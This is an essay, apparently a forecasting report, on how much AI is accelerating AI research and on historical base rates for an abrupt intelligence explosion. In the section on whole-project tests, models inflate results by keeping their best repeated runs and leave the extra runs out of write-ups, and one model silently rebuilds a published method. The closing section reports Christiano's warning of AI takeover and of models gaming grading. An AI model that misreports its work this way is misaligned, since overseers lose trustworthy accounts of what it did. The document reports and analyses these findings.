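With the same compute, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra estimates that AI now has to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

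That is more than hiring ten times as many people would achieve. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff informally report an even larger gain, of about twelve times. Such reports are weak evidence, because people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR study, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI tools than Anthropic's staff do.

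Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software has to contribute 1.8 units instead of three, which requires about 3.2 times as much labour as before, not counting any increase needed because ideas get harder to find.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

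Kwa (2026), in a note on METR's website, tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies about research. His colleagues don't all agree with the answer. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest model,

research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research.

The result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. The table shows three cases from Kwa's model, which assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

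| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When coding can't easily substitute for other research work, researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. When it can, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

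If coding and other research work were needed in fixed proportions, researchers couldn't use eight times as much code. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double the time they spent on other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. So if the new code is useful, other work isn't a strict bottleneck on coding.

But much of the extra code may not be useful. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person by 1.8, near the middle of that range, cuts the gain in research from 2.8 to about 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

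People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Rush put the real increase at closer to 2.5-fold. With that figure, Kwa's simplest formula gives only 1.6 times as much research.

For this reason METR (2026) separates "speed" from "value" in its survey of AI use. Anthropic gives an example of the difference. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a very large gain in speed, but nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so the company did not gain four years' worth of its usual work.

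Kwa's central guess is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He expects this to less than double the overall speed of research, because research also needs computing power. He cites a rule of thumb that researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast.

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are far apart, though they measure slightly different things. Kwa's figure is for the spring and covers only coding, while Cotra's is for the autumn and covers everything AI does. For both to be right, AI would have to help a great deal with work other than coding, or have become much more useful within about six months.

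A small experiment suggests that newer models help people considerably more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single task that a computer could score.

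### Agents that had to do a whole project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a method that would beat a strong older method. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

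Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous measure gives 35%, but it doesn't account for Sol's method slowing training down. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods instead of inventing one. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. This works because scores vary by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Sol's write-up left out the extra runs, and Fable 5's referred to them only in passing. Anyone using the results would have to check them all, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

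Newer models failed to match the paper's results even though they had probably seen it in training, so inventing the method wasn't the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Even so, Owen and Bye think recent models do far better at the task than models from a year earlier would have.

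Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, let agents choose their own approach to a research question. They took the questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded each agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

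They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken software and run hundreds of experiments with hardly any help. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents began with ideas much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

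The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers might be able to use the reviewers' judgments to train agents, and this weakness could disappear quickly. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

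Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. One of the researchers, Narayanan, expects human bottlenecks to last. However, the team published the reviews, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would also work under human supervision, by March 2028.

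OpenAI also says that its agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Taken literally, that means agents do three quarters of the work. But this is a share of labour, not of research progress, and many of those days may go on tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI itself doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as such measures.

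Anthropic wrote that setting direction is a single-digit fraction of the work, and that people might spend most of their time on it while Claude handles the rest. The Decoder misreported this as the company saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, which would mean that AI, rather than people, already leads the research.

OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a model called Luna. This is closer to AI building AI, but Luna is smaller than Sol and not its successor.

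### What people still do, and how fast that is changing

People still need to choose which problems matter, recognise when an approach has failed and decide which results to trust. Anthropic gives much the same list, and the agents in both tests failed at these tasks. Hong found that models had similar weaknesses in Epoch AI's own work, where they relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

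Anthropic's figures show how quickly some of the gaps are closing.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) |

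Progress is fastest on the tasks with the clearest goals. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast, so Claude is now far beyond human level at that task. The last row is the closest to research judgment, and it has improved the least. It also overstates Claude's ability, because Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude was the judge.

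In April Anthropic also published a case in which AI agents designed their own experiments to study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

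How much the remaining human work matters depends on what AI research mostly involves. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that researchers make progress in between by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research enormously without much judgment of its own. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a score on a known measure.

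### A gradual speed-up or an approach to a break?

So far the speed-up looks gradual. The change at Anthropic has built up over about a year, and no model has suddenly taken over a researcher's job. Growth in code output may even be slowing. By Kwa's figures, output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, so it more than doubled and then grew by about 40%.

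A company approaching a break could look much the same. Under Amdahl's law, research can't go more than 1/h times as fast when people still do a share h of the original work. If researchers are now 2.5 times as productive, the work left to people could be as much as 40% of what they used to do, and there is a long way to go. If they are ten times as productive, it is at most 10%, and automating the last few per cent would make an enormous difference. Kwa's and Cotra's estimates therefore put Anthropic at very different points on the same curve. (If fast work can partly replace slow work, the human share could be larger in both cases.)

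Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The pace took about a year to double, and if each further doubling takes half as long as the last, the pace becomes infinite a year from now. That requires a self-sustaining feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues and Naam both estimate that the loop is weaker than that. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and got a slower schedule, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

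Both extrapolations assume that research judgment will improve as steadily as the abilities companies can already measure. Tests of whole projects check this assumption better than counts of code do, and they should give earlier warning than the speed of progress. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Epoch AI plans to expand its own test.

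## How much should history count in a forecast?

History is a good guide to how often technologies improve abruptly when people do the research, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if machines did all of it, because that has never happened. People who accept the same historical record can therefore disagree widely about the chance of an abrupt takeoff, depending on which past cases they think resemble AI.

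### From a base rate to a forecast

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. To turn it into a forecast, one has to choose a unit, such as a year or a new record, and count how many of those units the forecast covers. If the chance of a jump in each unit is p and there are n units, the chance of at least one jump is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

AI Impacts found 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year. At that rate, the chance that a given trend will have at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. It also found 1.4 for every hundred new data points. If AI sets two records a year, ten years will add twenty data points, and the chance becomes 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%. The two forecasts use the same historical data and cover the same decade, but one counts discontinuities per year and the other per data point.

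The yearly calculation assumes that a jump is equally likely in any year, however much work people do. A year in which a few masons built tombs counts as much as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. If more research makes jumps more likely, 1% is too low.

The other calculation assumes that every new record has the same chance of being a jump. If companies released four small upgrades a year instead of two bigger ones, the forecast would rise from 25% to 43%, even though each upgrade would be less likely to be a jump. So 25% is probably too high for AI, where companies release new models so often. Both figures also come from trends that AI Impacts chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps.

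The base rate of large discontinuities is not a base rate for intelligence explosions. A large discontinuity, meaning a jump worth 100 years of progress, would be about 1,700 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than thirty times the whole gain since GPT-3.5. A much smaller jump could transform AI research, and an intelligence explosion could happen without any jump.

### Why the lack of an explosion so far is weak evidence

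Under Bayes' rule, the past should change someone's mind only to the extent that one theory made it more likely than another did. If two theories predicted it about equally well, it gives little reason to favour either.

Suppose someone is undecided between two theories. Believers think an explosion is likely once AI does nearly all AI research, but very unlikely before that. Sceptics think there will be no explosion even then. While people did the research, the believers' theory gave perhaps a 98% chance of no explosion, and the sceptics' theory gave 100%. There has been no explosion, so the probability of the believers' theory falls from 50% to

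(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.5%

The past is much stronger evidence against a bolder theory. If other believers had expected an explosion soon after computers overtook people at arithmetic and chess, and had given only a 30% chance of none by now, the same calculation would lower the probability of their theory from 50% to 23%.

Some believers did make predictions like that. Good guessed 1978. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Someone who keeps the theory but moves the date after each failed prediction should become less confident in the theory each time.

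Observing how the pace of AI progress changes as AI replaces people in the research would test whether believers or sceptics are right. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the returns to research effort. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

Suppose believers give that outcome an 80% chance after full automation, and sceptics give it 5%. Someone who started out giving the believers' theory a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 94% if the outcome occurred and lower it to 17% if it did not. Either result would be far more informative than all the centuries in which people did the research.

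That test is still some way off. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues want companies to report such figures regularly, along with the pace of efficiency gains and how they divide spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Outsiders could then see whether progress speeds up as the human share falls, and whether extra AI researchers achieve much without extra chips.

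Forecasters can also record their predictions before the evidence is available. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. They asked each participant to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If AI does reach that level in time, anyone can compare the estimates with what happened.

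### The case for starting from history

Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand the inside view. AI Impacts takes the outside view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. In an analysis last updated in 2020, it found no compelling reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely around AGI than in technology generally, where they are very rare. It still considered the question open, since many people who had thought about it disagreed.

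AI Impacts spends most of the analysis responding to arguments for treating AI as an exception. One argument is that once somebody builds a single AGI, they can quickly make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts argues that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse audio player, so there is no sudden jump in performance.

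Another reason is that the first AGI might be extremely good at something no earlier machine could do. New technologies sometimes start high on some measure. The first aeroplane, for instance, was already about 40 feet wide. But AI Impacts expects this to happen only on unimportant measures, because people have usually been making progress towards anything important by other means.

A third argument is that an AI able to replace a person at a whole job would have to match the person even at the AI's weakest skill, and would probably be far better at the rest. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to go anywhere, it might be superhuman at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can usually start using an AI's better skills before it can do the whole job, as drivers did with computer navigation.

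The reply to the argument for an intelligence explosion is that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Researchers have since built several such models, and some do suggest it, although estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether growth would accelerate. So the rarity of runaway feedback may have been a sufficient answer in 2020, but it no longer is.

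The reply about copies also depends on the previous model being able to do almost as much as the new one. If the previous model still needed a person for one slow step, a million copies of it would have had to wait for people, a delay that a million copies of the new model would avoid.

### Does progress average out in a crowded field?

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that jumps are likely to be especially rare in AI because thousands of researchers have divided the work into many smaller problems. Some of these problems depend on each other, so solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Others are alternative routes to the same improvement, so their contributions add up, and good and bad luck partly cancel out.

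Suppose, for example, that AI research consists of 100 problems, each of which adds an average of one unit of progress a year, give or take one unit. If one problem adds ten units in a year and the others add one each, the total is 109 instead of 100. If progress on each problem is independent of progress on the others, the total typically varies by only 10%.

But the averaging works much less well if the problems tend to have good years together. For n problems like these, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the typical variation in the total is

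√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

With 100 problems and a correlation of 0.25, that is 51% instead of 10%. With a million problems, it would still be about 50%.

Automated research could speed up progress on all 100 problems at about the same time, because an AI that did a researcher's job could work on them all at once. The paper accepts this. It expects AI ability to rise smoothly in relation to computing power, data and research effort, but doesn't claim the same about progress over time. The paper says that if AI reached an expert level at machine-learning research, there would be a significant chance of "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time", because research effort would rise sharply.

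This argument therefore gives little support to someone who doubts an abrupt intelligence explosion. It is a reason to doubt that an ordinary research programme will suddenly produce a far better AI, but Good's argument is about what happens when the amount of research increases very rapidly.

The paper also makes an exception for paradigm shifts, after which Google DeepMind would have to rethink its safety plans. A radically different training method within the current approach could also cause a jump, though the paper considers this unlikely. It finds the argument from thresholds the most convincing of the arguments for future jumps. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. Even so, average performance with this technique improves smoothly as models grow.

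The evidence from AI itself mostly supports the paper. In one study it cites, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train that model. The paper also looked for tasks on which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and found only a few. In both examples it describes, the newer model used roughly ten times as much computing power as the older one, or more.

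The historical evidence is thinner. The paper bases its claim that jumps are rare in heavily optimised fields on AI Impacts' count of past discontinuities, so the two are not independent evidence. That count also does not test whether effort makes jumps rarer.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Yudkowsky objects that past patterns are a poor guide once the process behind them changes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he relates this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern can break down when a government changes its policy because of it. For example, nobody has ever robbed the gold vault at Fort Knox, but someone might if the government removed the guards because of that record.

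Yudkowsky thinks AI would change the process of invention itself. People have improved their tools for thousands of years with brains that stayed much the same, whereas AI researchers could improve the minds that do the research. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, he named five things in 2008 that could make progress abrupt: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. The paper agrees that cycles and recursion could speed up progress drastically over time. Yudkowsky also prefers a different precedent, the arrival of humans.

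The trouble with this objection is that anyone can call their favourite case special. Most of the technologies that enthusiasts said would break with the past did not. But sceptics also choose their comparisons, and that choice can affect the forecast more than any later calculation.

| Past cases | What happened | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trends, counted by year | 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year | 1% |
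| Technology trends, counted by record | 1.4 large robust jumps per 100 data points | 25%, with two records a year |
| Faster phases of world growth, counted by year | 2 in about 10,000 years | 0.2% |
| Faster phases of world growth, counted by doublings of output | 2 in about 15 doublings | 6%, with growth of 3% a year |
| Research fields that machines took over completely | No cases | No estimate |

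The two rows on world growth rest on only two events, farming and industry, so neither percentage deserves much trust. The last row, which describes the situation believers in an explosion have in mind, is empty. A forecast therefore has to depend partly on how the feedback loop works, though the empty row doesn't make an explosion likely.

A forecaster who isn't sure which comparison is right can combine them. Suppose someone puts 80% of their trust in a historical rate that gives a 1% chance of an abrupt takeoff, and 20% in a model of the feedback loop that gives 30%. Their overall estimate is

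(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 6.8%

Most of that probability comes from the model the forecaster trusts less. To get below 2%, they would have to put more than 96% of their trust in the historical rate. A low base rate is therefore a good reason to doubt an abrupt takeoff, but it justifies near-certainty that one won't happen only if the forecaster is also nearly certain that AI belongs with the past cases.

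Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mostly about philosophies of history and technological change. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider this transformation inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

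According to Fisher and Severini, both camps have to answer three questions that science cannot settle. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? How far back and how far ahead should a forecast look? And will innovations outpace bottlenecks, keep pace with them, or fall behind?

Their best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth throughout the history of technology, while Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve that will flatten out. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the flattening will take. Modis has also made mistakes using S-curves. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, and in the United States it has since passed 90%.

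Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that intelligence can be artificial, that long-run patterns persist and that growth will stay exponential. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but it applies less well to Good's argument, which depends on a strong feedback loop in AI research rather than a law of history. Companies can measure the strength of that loop, so at least part of the dispute is becoming less philosophical.

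### How the two camps' predictions turned out

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a prediction that would distinguish their views before any takeoff, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, according to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests at 4%.

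In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had considered this twice as likely as Christiano did, so on this evidence alone, someone who trusted them equally before should now give Yudkowsky's view twice as much weight as Christiano's. If no model had reached that score, they should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (92% ÷ 84%).

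The result is weaker evidence about takeoff. Neither man thought gold was likely, and neither company's model solved the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano wrote before the contest that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had underestimated its speed, but progress can be faster than expected and still be smooth.

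Other forecasters have made the same mistake. In late 2025 the median expert on a panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set is so small that this meant solving only five problems.

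In spring 2026 the same panel predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When the survey began, AI could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. If that length doubled every 3.5 months, as the length at a 50% success rate recently has, it would pass eight hours around January 2027. So the experts were predicting a sharp slowdown. Their record is a reason to distrust forecasts that AI progress will soon fall below its trend, but it isn't evidence of a coming jump.

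### What AI researchers expect

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of the field. Asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty years.

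The survey also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median researcher thought there was a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct. The answers to all these questions were nearly the same as in 2016, even though AI had changed enormously.

These researchers were experts on AI, not on forecasting. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later, as Live Science reported in September 2026. The researchers' estimates also shifted by 69 years depending on the wording of the question, so they should not carry much weight. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform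 people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* only by 2116.

In a smaller, more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about the newest systems but also have more reason to believe in them. The sample leaned towards people interested in the subject, because Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

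In September 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that the existing evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but that it is still preliminary and mixed. Based on recent trends, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months. Chan's co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

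Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, is also worried about the next few years. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to a Forbes Australia report that month, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. He meant AI systems taking control from people, which does not require a sudden jump in ability. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores more than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.
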